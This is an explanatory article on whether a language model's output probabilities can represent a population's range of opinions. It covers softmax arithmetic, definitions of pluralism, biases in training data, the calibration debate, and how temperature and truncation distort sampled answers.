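# Can a Language Model's Output Distribution Represent Multiple Perspectives?

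## How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. Given a prompt, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software then picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the software picks each piece according to probabilities, the same question can get different answers.

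Some researchers see a use for that spread. People disagree about politics, morals and taste, and a model that always gave the same answer to a contested question would leave many of them out. A model whose answers varied as people's do could, in principle, stand in for a whole population. For instance, survey designers could test questions on it before paying for real respondents.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models handle disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine a city asking its residents whether to expand its car-free streets. Half want a broad expansion (answer A), 30% want an expansion with exemptions (B), and 20% want to keep current access (C). Suppose a language model is asked the same question and gives A a probability of 88%, B 7% and C 5%. The order matches the residents' preferences, but the proportions are far off. To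 judge whether the model represents the residents in any sense, we need to know where these probabilities come from.

### From tokens to whole responses

A model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words but sometimes fragments of words or single characters. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers without technical training, Barolo (2026) writes that a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Developers commonly build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a procedure that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so replacing it with d gives dcddc. Replacing dc with e then gives ede, which reduces the original eight letters to three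 tokens. On real text, the same procedure turns most common words into single tokens.

At every step the model takes in the prompt together with the tokens written so far and produces one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

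P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a simplified version of the street question, the prompt asks for a letter and only the tokens A, B and C have logits large enough to matter. If those logits are 2.87, 0.34 and 0, their exponentials are about 17.6, 1.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 88%, 7% and 5%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. Matching the residents' 50/30/20 split would require logits of roughly 0.92, 0.41 and 0. The model's gap between A and C is about three times as wide as that, which makes its odds of A over C nearly 18 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

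Most responses run to more than one token. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

The last factor is the probability that the response stops there, which the model assigns to a special end token. If "Expand" has probability 0.6 as the first token, "broadly" has 0.5 after it, and the end token has 0.9 after that, the response "Expand broadly" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this product, the log-probability, because logarithms turn a long multiplication into a sum. Some companies do not release these numbers for their models, but Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that repeated sampling can often approximate them.

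The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt make up the model's output distribution, and a single response drawn at random from it is a sample. (Decoding settings, which the user or developer chooses, can alter the odds before the draw.)

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that a model's next-token probabilities can sum to 1 at every step without defining a probability distribution over finite responses, because the probabilities of those responses can sum to less than 1. For example, suppose a model's chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance that it never stops is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to 1/2, so the probabilities of all finite responses sum to only 1/2. This problem matters little in practice because, according to Wagner and Abend, common language models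 meet the mathematical conditions that rule it out.

### One view, many wordings

The chain rule gives the probability of a particular string of text, but many different strings can express the same view. A response in favour of answer A might read "Expand them broadly" or "Yes, across the whole city", or it might discuss air quality for three paragraphs before reaching the same conclusion. Each of these strings has its own probability, which is tiny for a long string even if the opinion it expresses is ordinary. For example, a 200-token response in which every token has probability 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

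The probability of the view is the sum over all the strings that express it. Wagner and Abend write this with a function φ that maps each string to what it refers to:

P(view v | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every string y for which φ(y) = v

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because responses have no fixed length and the number of possible strings is infinite. Even strings of exactly ten tokens number about 10⁴⁷ with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to draw many independent samples and average the results. The share of samples that express a view is then an estimate of its probability. This estimate is correct on average, and with M samples its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/M) for a view of probability p. With a hundred samples, the standard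 error is 5 percentage points for a 50% view and about 2 points for a 5% view. The second error is nearly half the probability being estimated, so minority views need more samples for the same relative precision. Re and colleagues propose a method that reuses the next-token probabilities computed during sampling, and in many of their tests it achieves the same precision with fewer samples.

Defining φ also takes human judgement. Wagner and Abend ask what a program should do with "probably heads" when the permitted outcomes of a coin toss are heads and tails. Some responses to the street question are even harder to classify. A response that favours expansion "once the buses can cope" could go under A or B, and a response that lays out all three positions fits none of the categories.

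Researchers often avoid the sum by listing the permitted answers and comparing only the probabilities of the listed strings, or of the letters that label them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the list contains full wordings, a correct answer can lose to a wrong one because some of the probability of the correct concept goes to synonyms that are not on the list. For example, "computer" and "PC" divide the probability of a single concept between them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the unlisted strings cannot change the winner if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two listed answers.

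That is reassuring for an exam, where only the most probable answer counts, but much less so for opinions, where the share of every answer matters. Suppose the three listed wordings hold 80% (A), 6% (B) and 5% (C) of the probability, and the missing 9% consists entirely of paraphrases of B. A is still easily the most probable answer, but B's true share is 15%, more than double the listed 6%.

### Base models and post-trained models

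The logits depend on a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which developers set in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through the network, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They describe the formal goal as making the model's distribution over text as close as possible to that of the training data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). This goal favours matching frequencies. If half of the passages that open in a certain way continue with A, 30% with B and 20% with C, the best possible model gives those continuations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.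 However, these are frequencies in written text, which may differ from those in a population. A base model that receives only a question may also follow it with another question, because web pages often do.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The rewards may depend on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the output is verifiably correct. A post-trained model still computes logits and applies the softmax, but its weights have changed and so has its output distribution, which is one way a split like 88/7/5 can arise. Developers can also make several versions from one base model. *Olmo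 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three: a Think version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, an Instruct version that answers directly, and an RL-Zero version that goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. Each has its own output distribution, so a claim about the opinions of "Olmo 3" is incomplete unless it specifies the version. For the Think version, the probability of an answer is an even larger sum, because it includes every stretch of reasoning that could come before that answer.

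### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give three definitions of what it means for a model to represent several perspectives, each with a condition that the model either meets or fails to meet. Their paper, *Position*, is a research agenda for AI systems that serve people with different values.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, a model M is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one, usually within a single response. For the street question,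 such a response would set out A, B and C. The definition does not weight reasonable answers by their frequency, so a position with 20% support must be included just as one with 50% must.

A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of perspectives, such as schools of thought, cultures or particular values, if it can reflect each of them on request. Formally, for every perspective a in the set, the response M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. In Wu and Bodhwani's version of the street example, the model is asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, and it passes if its response explains and follows that priority coherently. A change in the output is not enough, because a model can react to the name of a group with a stereotype of it.

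Distributional pluralism is the kind that bears directly on the output distribution. A model has it with respect to a reference population G if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of G are:

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x) for every answer y

The right-hand side usually comes from a survey, so it has its own sampling error. The condition is also undefined until someone specifies the population G. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population should be for a general product like ChatGPT, but don't answer. If nearly everyone in G gives the same answer, a model meets the condition by nearly always giving that answer, so the condition doesn't require variety in itself.

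These conditions can conflict. A model that answered every question about streets with a survey of all three positions would satisfy the Overton condition, but its answers would give no frequencies of A, B and C to compare with the residents'. A model that sampled its answers at 50/30/20 would satisfy the distributional condition, but a person who asked once would see only one position and no sign of the others. Wagner and Abend criticize sampling in general because it hides the plurality it is meant to represent. Steerability is separate from both conditions. The 88/7/5 model might produce a flawless argument for C whenever a user requests one.

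### Measuring the gap, and what it leaves open

Total variation distance puts a number on how far a model is from the distributional condition. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the model and the residents,

TV = ½ (|0.88 − 0.50| + |0.07 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.20|) = ½ (0.38 + 0.23 + 0.15) = 0.38

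The figure means that matching the residents would require moving 38 points of probability away from A, with 23 going to B and 15 to C. A model that always answered A would be at a distance of 0.50 from the residents.

A model that gave each of the three answers equal probability would have a distance of only 0.17. This model would contain no information about the residents, yet it would come closer to their answers than the model that ranks their views correctly. So a small distance on one question is weak evidence that a model represents anyone's views.

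The distance between a model's answers and people's answers also applies only to the population being compared. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. The first option is chosen by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but the model assigns it 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. When the groups are pooled, people and model both split 50/50, so the distance is 0, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

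This arithmetic does not require a model to contain any information about people. The softmax turns any logits into positive probabilities that sum to 1, so every model has a distribution over responses by construction, and even a network with random, untrained weights has one over answers about streets. Whether the distribution represents anyone's perspectives is partly an empirical question. To test it, one specifies a prompt, a population and a rule for sorting responses into views, then compares P_M(v | x) with P_G(v | x) across many questions.

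The other part is the conceptual question of whether a match in frequencies would amount to representation, and which of a model's numbers should match. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of the answer letters with the stated distribution, which is the percentages a model writes when asked how a group's answers are spread. The stated distribution was closer to the distribution of human opinion. But it is generated text, and it need not match the probabilities that determine which answer the model gives. A model could write "50, 30, 20" about the residents and still give answer A 88% of the time.

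## What an output probability stands for

The 88% in the street example is the probability that the model produces text in favour of answer A. Reading it as the model's confidence that A is right, or as its estimate of the share of residents who would agree, replaces a probability of text with a different quantity. Wagner and Abend argue that much published research does this without justifying it.

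Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone asks a language model how the next toss will come out. At least four distributions over the words "heads" and "tails" could matter:

| Distribution | What it describes | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Text | how often each answer appears in writing | 80% |
| Response | how often a system should give each answer to score best | 100% |
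| Event | how often each outcome happens | 70% |
| Population | how many people would give each answer | 90% |

The 80% and the 90% are invented, but there are reasons for such gaps. Models favour the word "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin. People who have to guess tend to add some randomness to their choices, so a few will call tails on a coin biased towards heads. Since all four distributions cover the same two words, nobody can tell from an output probability alone which of them it tracks, if any.

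### Estimation and prediction

Distribution estimation means learning from samples how often each outcome occurs. Pre-training is distribution estimation, so if 80% of the coin flips in the training text land heads, the ideal base model gives "heads" a probability of 80%. Response prediction means giving one answer and being scored on whether it is correct. Wagner and Abend base their argument on the fact that these two tasks have different ideal solutions.

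Let p be the coin's probability of heads, and let a system answer "heads" with probability q. It is right when the answer and the coin are both heads or both tails:

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

If a coin lands heads with probability p and a system answers "heads" with probability q, the system's expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. With p = 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4q, so a system that copies the coin by answering "heads" 70% of the time is right on 58% of tosses, while one that always answers "heads" is right on 70%. Because 2p − 1 is positive whenever p is above one half, accuracy rises with q for every coin that favours heads. Always answering "heads" is therefore the best policy for both a 51% coin and a 99% coin, and an output probability of 100% shows which side is more likely but not how much more likely.

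Rewards in post-training have the same effect, because developers attach them to single responses. The distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained model, so the model's distribution keeps some spread. A model can also end up predicting without any reward. If the text that follows questions like "Which side will it land on?" comes mostly from people trying to guess right, a faithful estimate of that text is a distribution of guesses.

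To show how the prompt changes the ideal output, Wagner and Abend imagine an author who writes the answer, with beliefs and goals that the prompt implies. When the prompt is ordinary text with no instruction, the probabilities partly reflect habits of wording. If the author has seen the toss of a coin weighted 70/30 and always reports it truthfully, the output probabilities should also be 70/30. But real writers leave out what seems obvious, and some lie or misperceive. Language models have associated bananas with green, for instance, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

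When the author has not seen the toss and has to guess, the model's output probabilities match the coin's bias if the author is right about that bias and guesses heads and tails at random in those proportions. An author trying to be right would always guess the more likely side, so the probabilities would not match the bias even if the author knew it exactly.

The same split appears in ordinary language. A base model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" about as often as its training text does. If "are" is the most frequent continuation, a model asked which word is most likely to come next should answer "are" almost every time. Wagner and Abend reject the expectation that these two probabilities of "are" should match.

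Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. The accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is "70%", so a system that aims at accuracy has no reason to say anything else. A scoring rule can enforce this. If heads has probability p and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability s and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the expected penalty is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is lowest at s = p. They concede that the probabilities models write out are often inaccurate, but they attribute this to a lack of knowledge or reasoning, which they think better models can overcome without changing the objective.

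### A base model as a source of many authors

Another reading of the output distribution is closer to representing a population. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes up a suggestion by the pseudonymous writer Janus that a language model simulates characters. It compares the model to an improvising performer, because the model does not settle on one role in advance. At each point in a conversation, there is a distribution over the characters who could have produced the text so far, and every new line narrows it.

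They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks with it. A model picks no object, and only generates answers that are consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may appear that fits the same answers equally well. (A model that first writes its choice down, for example in hidden notes, can commit to one.)

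Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. The probability of an utterance u after a context c is an average over possible authors z, where z includes a person's beliefs, emotions and goals:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Sampling is then like randomly picking an author who might have written the context and letting that author continue. Kang and colleagues add that the model approaches the true distribution of human utterances only if the training corpus is representative.

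One study tested seven base models and their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned real human replies about the same probability per token as their own samples. The post-trained models assigned far higher probability to their own output than to human replies. This is good evidence that base models estimate the distribution of dialogue text, but the study did not test whether they reproduce the share of people who hold an opinion.

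The difference matters because the weights p(z | c) depend on how much text each group writes, and some people write more than others. Suppose 100 residents split 50/30/20 between views A, B and C on the car-free streets. Supporters of A and B write one post each, while supporters of C, who are angry, write four each. C then accounts for 80 of the 160 posts, so a perfect base model of this forum would give C a probability of 50%, though only 20% of residents hold that view. Many of the authors in the mixture are invented characters, since the training data also contains novels and screenplays.

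A sample also does not correspond to a respondent who can answer a second question. Answers to two separate prompts may reflect two different authors, so a researcher who wants to know whether supporters of car-free streets also favour higher fuel taxes has to include the first answer in the second prompt. Kang and colleagues make the same point about personas, noting that a few demographic traits fit many different people and that independent runs will fill in the rest differently.

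Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and took no position on whether characters exist as separate representations inside the network. The reading fits post-trained models less well, because post-training gives a model one voice that depends much less on context. Some of that voice seems to remain even when the model plays a character. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play the characters of 40 stories, and the replays converged. The most common ending was a standstill in which the characters all kept their goals, avoided irreversible moves and waited.

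### Why training text is a biased sample of opinion

People without internet access can't write the web text that language models are trained on. In 2021, about 97% of people in Northern Europe were online, compared with an average of 60% across countries, and in Africa 37% of men used the internet but only 20% of women did. The largest source of training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *What's in the Box?* (2021) reports that Common Crawl over-represents younger English speakers from developed countries, and *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) reports that over 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English.

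Developers then choose which text to keep. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI collected pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit that had at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that Reddit's users were mostly male (71% in 2016), young and liberal-leaning, so their tastes shaped GPT-2's training data.

Those models are several generations old, but newer datasets are skewed too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three open model families. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side. Among those, there were 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two post-training datasets, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to 1.

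Ceron and colleagues also compared each dataset's stance on eight policy issues with the stance of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This does not establish that the data caused the models' stances, because each correlation rests on only eight points and nobody altered the data to see whether the model would change. The ratios are also based on document counts, so measuring how far the text departs from what any group of people thinks would require a survey for comparison.

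*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compares language models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with training text and with a survey of at least 1,500 people per ruling. Xu and colleagues drew 30 answers per case from each of eight post-trained models and estimated the training text's support for each ruling from documents on the same topic. They could examine the exact pre-training corpus for only two models, both versions of OLMo, whose answers correlated with the corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. For six of the eight models, the answers had no significant correlation with those of the survey respondents.

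One of the exceptions, Llama 3 70B, had a correlation of 0.53 with a stand-in for its training data and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The retrieved documents are also only a rough measure of what a corpus contains. Still, the results fit the view that a model's answers follow the text distribution, which can differ a good deal from the population distribution. Pollsters correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but web text rarely comes with the information about its authors that this would require.

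### The dispute over concentrated answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, look at the same gaps and call them miscalibration. In the usual sense, a system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence turn out to be right 70% of the time. Hu and colleagues widen the term to cover four kinds of mismatch:

- *Probabilistic* miscalibration is a failure to follow a distribution that the prompt specifies, such as a fair coin flip.
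- *Semantic* miscalibration is a gap between a model's confidence in a claim and how often such claims are correct. A model that firmly states that "strawberry" contains two Rs has this fault.
- *Distributional* miscalibration is the concentration of answers in a narrow range when many are valid. The target is a reference distribution, which someone has to estimate.
- *Metacognitive* miscalibration is a misjudgement of the model's own competence, as when it spends a thousand tokens working out 2 + 3.

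The distributional kind is the one relevant to opinions. Hu and colleagues cite models that answer survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, which they describe as hallucinating a consensus. By their standard, an 88/7/5 split is miscalibrated for residents who split 50/30/20.

Wagner and Abend consider this kind of diagnosis a category error when the task is to give the best answer. A model that concentrates its output on the best guess will give that guess a higher probability than its chance of being correct, as when it puts 100% on "heads" for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. What researchers report as overconfidence is then optimal under the objective. Wagner and Abend extend the argument to mode collapse, which may also be optimal when a prompt is phrased as a question, because the phrasing turns it into a prediction task.

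On factual questions, the two papers agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Hu and colleagues accept that token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness after post-training, and they allow other measures of confidence, including percentages that the model writes out. They also consider the objection that users often just want the single best answer, and reply that this depends on the application but that a reliable measure of uncertainty should always be available, whether or not the user sees it. Wagner and Abend could accept nearly all of this, as long as the model states its uncertainty in writing.

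The main disagreement is over how to interpret a bare question and where a model should keep its information on the spread of answers. Hu and colleagues hold that a subjective question has a distribution of valid answers and that the output distribution should cover it. In their view, base models already have this coverage and post-training damages it. Wagner and Abend interpret the question as a request for the best response, which on a contested matter would be a description of the disagreement. If they are right, the output probabilities don't need repair.

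In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) recommend using a text classifier's output distribution only to represent human disagreement, and estimating the risk of error by other means, such as a separate module. If a classifier gives every label the same probability, this could mean that people disagree about the label or that the prediction is untrustworthy. To test the probabilities as a measure of confidence, researchers need many inputs, because the test is whether about 90 of every 100 predictions made at 90% are correct. To test them as a measure of human disagreement, researchers compare the probabilities for each input with the labels that several people gave it.

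Wagner and Abend's argument is strongest where accuracy has a clear meaning. A coin toss has a result, and always answering "heads" gets more results right. Whether to expand car-free streets has no result to check, so a model that nearly always answers A is maximising something else, such as the approval of the people who rated its answers. That may be optimal for its training objective and still make the model useless to a survey designer. Hu and colleagues can call the output miscalibrated only relative to a reference distribution, which a bare question doesn't supply. A prompt such as "Answer as one resident of this city, chosen at random" does specify one, and a model that then answers A 88% of the time has made an error by either argument.

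### Choosing the population

Someone still has to decide whose answers count. Wu and Bodhwani sort the options into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. Of the 18 cases of distributional pluralism that they classify, ten use countries or regions, five use subgroups and only three use a population without such divisions. When groups don't overlap and together make up the population, the overall distribution is their weighted average:

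P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here w_g is group g's share of the population. As in the earlier example of two groups with opposite views, a match with the average can hide errors within each group. In one of the Supreme Court cases that Xu and colleagues used, the Court ruled that states could not prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the people surveyed, 53.6% agreed with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A model that agreed with the Court 53.6% of the time would match the public as a whole but be about 24 percentage points away from each party.

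Smaller groups make the target more specific but harder to measure. With 1,500 respondents, the standard error of an even split is about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing the same people into 20 equal groups leaves 75 in each, and the standard error rises to nearly 6 points. A model could then differ from a group's measured opinion by several points because of sampling error alone.

The right target distribution depends on who should have a say, which is a political question that better surveys would not settle. The residents of the imaginary city split 50/30/20, but suppose that one commuter drives in for every two residents, and that commuters split 10/20/70. Counting everyone who uses the streets gives 37% for A, 27% for B and 37% for C, so the residents' clear preference for A becomes a tie between A and C.

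### Popularity and truth

Distributional pluralism requires a model to repeat a chosen population's views in proportion to how many people hold them, including the harmful and false ones. Sorensen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their definition. Wagner and Abend give the example of the question "Is Earth flat or round?" To match a 2022 survey of American adults, a distributionally pluralistic model would answer "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%.

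Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a filter for reasonable answers might help. Removing "flat" and rescaling the rest gives 89% for "round" and 11% for "not sure". The model then no longer matches the population, and it still answers "not sure" about a settled fact one time in nine, because the remaining answers are weighted by popularity. Wagner and Abend would have the model weight answers by the evidence instead. The 10% for "flat" would then belong in the answer to a question about how many Americans believe that the Earth is flat.

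Even when people disagree honestly about a fact, the share who give an answer is a poor estimate of the chance that it is true. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will typically give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that assigned 60% probability to the majority's answer would be far too cautious. If the judges share a misconception, this calculation fails and the majority may well be wrong. How well a headcount indicates the truth therefore depends on why people err, which the headcount doesn't show.

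Contested values are different because there is no agreed result to score answers against. A 50/30/20 split over car-free streets describes what residents want, and more evidence about the streets need not reduce their disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues try to separate such questions from those with a *correct* answer, which they define as one that someone can conclusively verify or that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. Both this definition and the earlier one of a *reasonable* answer accept agreement in place of evidence, so a false belief with enough supporters could qualify as reasonable. The definitions need a further rule that conclusive evidence outranks support. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, such as safety, but don't state that one.

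Treating every view equally would not solve the problem either. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a fringe position gets the same standing as a well-supported one. Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend equal amounts of left- and right-leaning training text, because giving all opinions the same opportunity could mean including defenses of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their training data contains, so that others can trace a model's leanings to their source.

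Many real questions mix facts with values. Researchers can measure whether car-free streets reduce air pollution, and a model's answer should follow the evidence even if most residents believe otherwise. But residents can disagree about how much cleaner air is worth to someone who needs to park near home without any of them being mistaken. A single distribution over A, B and C combines both kinds of disagreement, so a model could match it exactly while reproducing the residents' factual errors along with their priorities.

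## Whether repeated sampling gives the intended distribution

Suppose a survey designer asks the 88/7/5 model the street question a thousand times, in a new conversation each time. About 880 answers will favour A, 70 will favour B and 50 will favour C, with some sampling error. If the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged (a temperature of 1 and no truncation, both explained below), the samples follow the output distribution exactly. This follows from the chain rule, since drawing each token with its own probability draws each complete response with the probability the model assigns to it.

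Repeated samples follow the model's output distribution, which need not match the one a user requests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Over 200 separate requests, it chose the first option about 98% of the time. Yet when asked to write out target distributions of this kind as percentages, it did so almost perfectly. This is a knowledge-sampling gap, in which a model can state a distribution that its samples do not follow. The sampling software worked correctly, but the request had not changed the model's output distribution to 50/30/20.

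### Temperature and truncation

Users and developers can alter the probabilities before each draw. The most common control is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

P_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly. As T approaches 0, the chance of sampling the most probable token approaches 1.

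At a temperature of 3, the 88/7/5 model's probabilities become their cube roots, which are 0.958, 0.412 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum gives about 55%, 24% and 21%, and the total variation distance from the residents falls from 0.38 to 0.06. No single temperature gives an exact match, because matching the residents' ratio of A to B takes a temperature of about 5.0, while matching their ratio of A to C takes about 3.1. The designer also has to know the residents' split to choose the temperature, and a temperature that improves the match on one question can worsen it on another. If residents split 90/6/4 on some other proposal and the model matched them perfectly, a temperature of 3 would make that near-consensus look like a dispute by changing the model's answers to 57/23/20.

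Temperature cannot correct the order of the answers either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove this from the temperature formula in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Sampling at temperature T divides the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities by T, so the more probable answer stays more probable. If most residents preferred C but a model that answers with a single letter favored A, no temperature would put C ahead of A.

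The other common control is truncation, which discards the less probable tokens and rescales the rest. If S is the set of tokens that remain, each of them gets

P′(token i) = P(token i) / Σ P(token j), summing over the tokens j in S

and every other token gets 0. The rules differ in how they choose S:

- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Top-p* ranks the tokens and keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p.
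- *Min-p* keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

With k = 2 or p = 0.9, the street model gives A 93% of the time and B 7%. It never gives C, although a fifth of the residents hold that view.

These controls also act together. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) used the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models: a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. At that temperature, 88/7/5 becomes roughly 98/1/1. A alone exceeds 95%, so top-p removes B and C. A designer who sampled a thousand answers with these settings would get A every time and could easily conclude that the model assigned no probability to the other views.

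### Views with several wordings

Temperature preserves the order of strings by probability, but not necessarily the order of views, because a view can be worded in many ways. Suppose view A has one wording with a probability of 0.4, and view B has three wordings with 0.2 each. At temperature 1, B has 60% of the probability and A has 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so A's single wording gets 0.4² = 0.16 and B's three get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 in total. After rescaling, A has 0.16 / 0.28, or about 57%, and becomes the majority view. A high temperature favours the view with more wordings, and at T = 2, B's share rises to 68%.

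This calculation assumes that the software draws each wording in one step. Real wordings usually run to several tokens, and the software applies temperature to each token in turn, so Skobelev and colleagues warn that results proved for whole responses may not hold. In the example, suppose B's three wordings all begin with the same token. That token has a probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for the first token of A's wording, so at T = 0.5 B's share rises to 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. If the three wordings begin with different tokens, A has the larger share, at 57%. The same temperature can therefore raise or lower a view's share, depending on whether its wordings start with the same token. To measure the model's own distribution over views, a researcher has to sample at temperature 1 without truncation.

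### Requesting a distribution

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested whether models can sample from a distribution named in the prompt. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 15 distributions, from a weighted coin and a bell curve to shapes few people outside statistics would recognise. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 numbers in two ways. In batch generation, the model wrote the whole list in one response. With independent requests, it answered 1,000 separate prompts with one number each and could not see its earlier answers. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, then applied a statistical test that a true random source would pass 99% of the time.

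With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed for none of the distributions, and Llama 4 Scout passed only for the weighted coin. With batch generation, the median pass rate was slightly higher at 7%, or one distribution in 15, and GPT-4o had the highest rate at 40%.

A model can fail the test with only a small error. With 1,000 tosses of a coin weighted 70/30, the test rejects a model that gives heads 66% of the time, and a survey designer might accept that four-point error. But many of the errors were much larger. On the weighted coin, five models were off by about as much as if they had given the more likely outcome in all 1,000 requests. Always giving that outcome is the best way to guess a toss, but these prompts asked for a random draw.

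Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and measured how far, on average, the samples would have to move to match that distribution. The distance was 0.02 when the model gave the numbers in a batch and 0.16 when they came from independent requests. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25.

A batch has an advantage because each new number can depend on the ones before it. If a list contains too many high numbers, the model can add some low ones. But for the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested at different list lengths, the error grew once the lists passed 1,000 numbers.

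The failures also occur with prompts about people. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat and specified the proportion of each sex and ethnic group, based on the US census. The target for men was 49.5%, but GPT-4o made 75% of the people men, while Llama 4 Scout made 97% of them women. GPT-4o included no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%. The prompt also specified seven equally common coat colours, and Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

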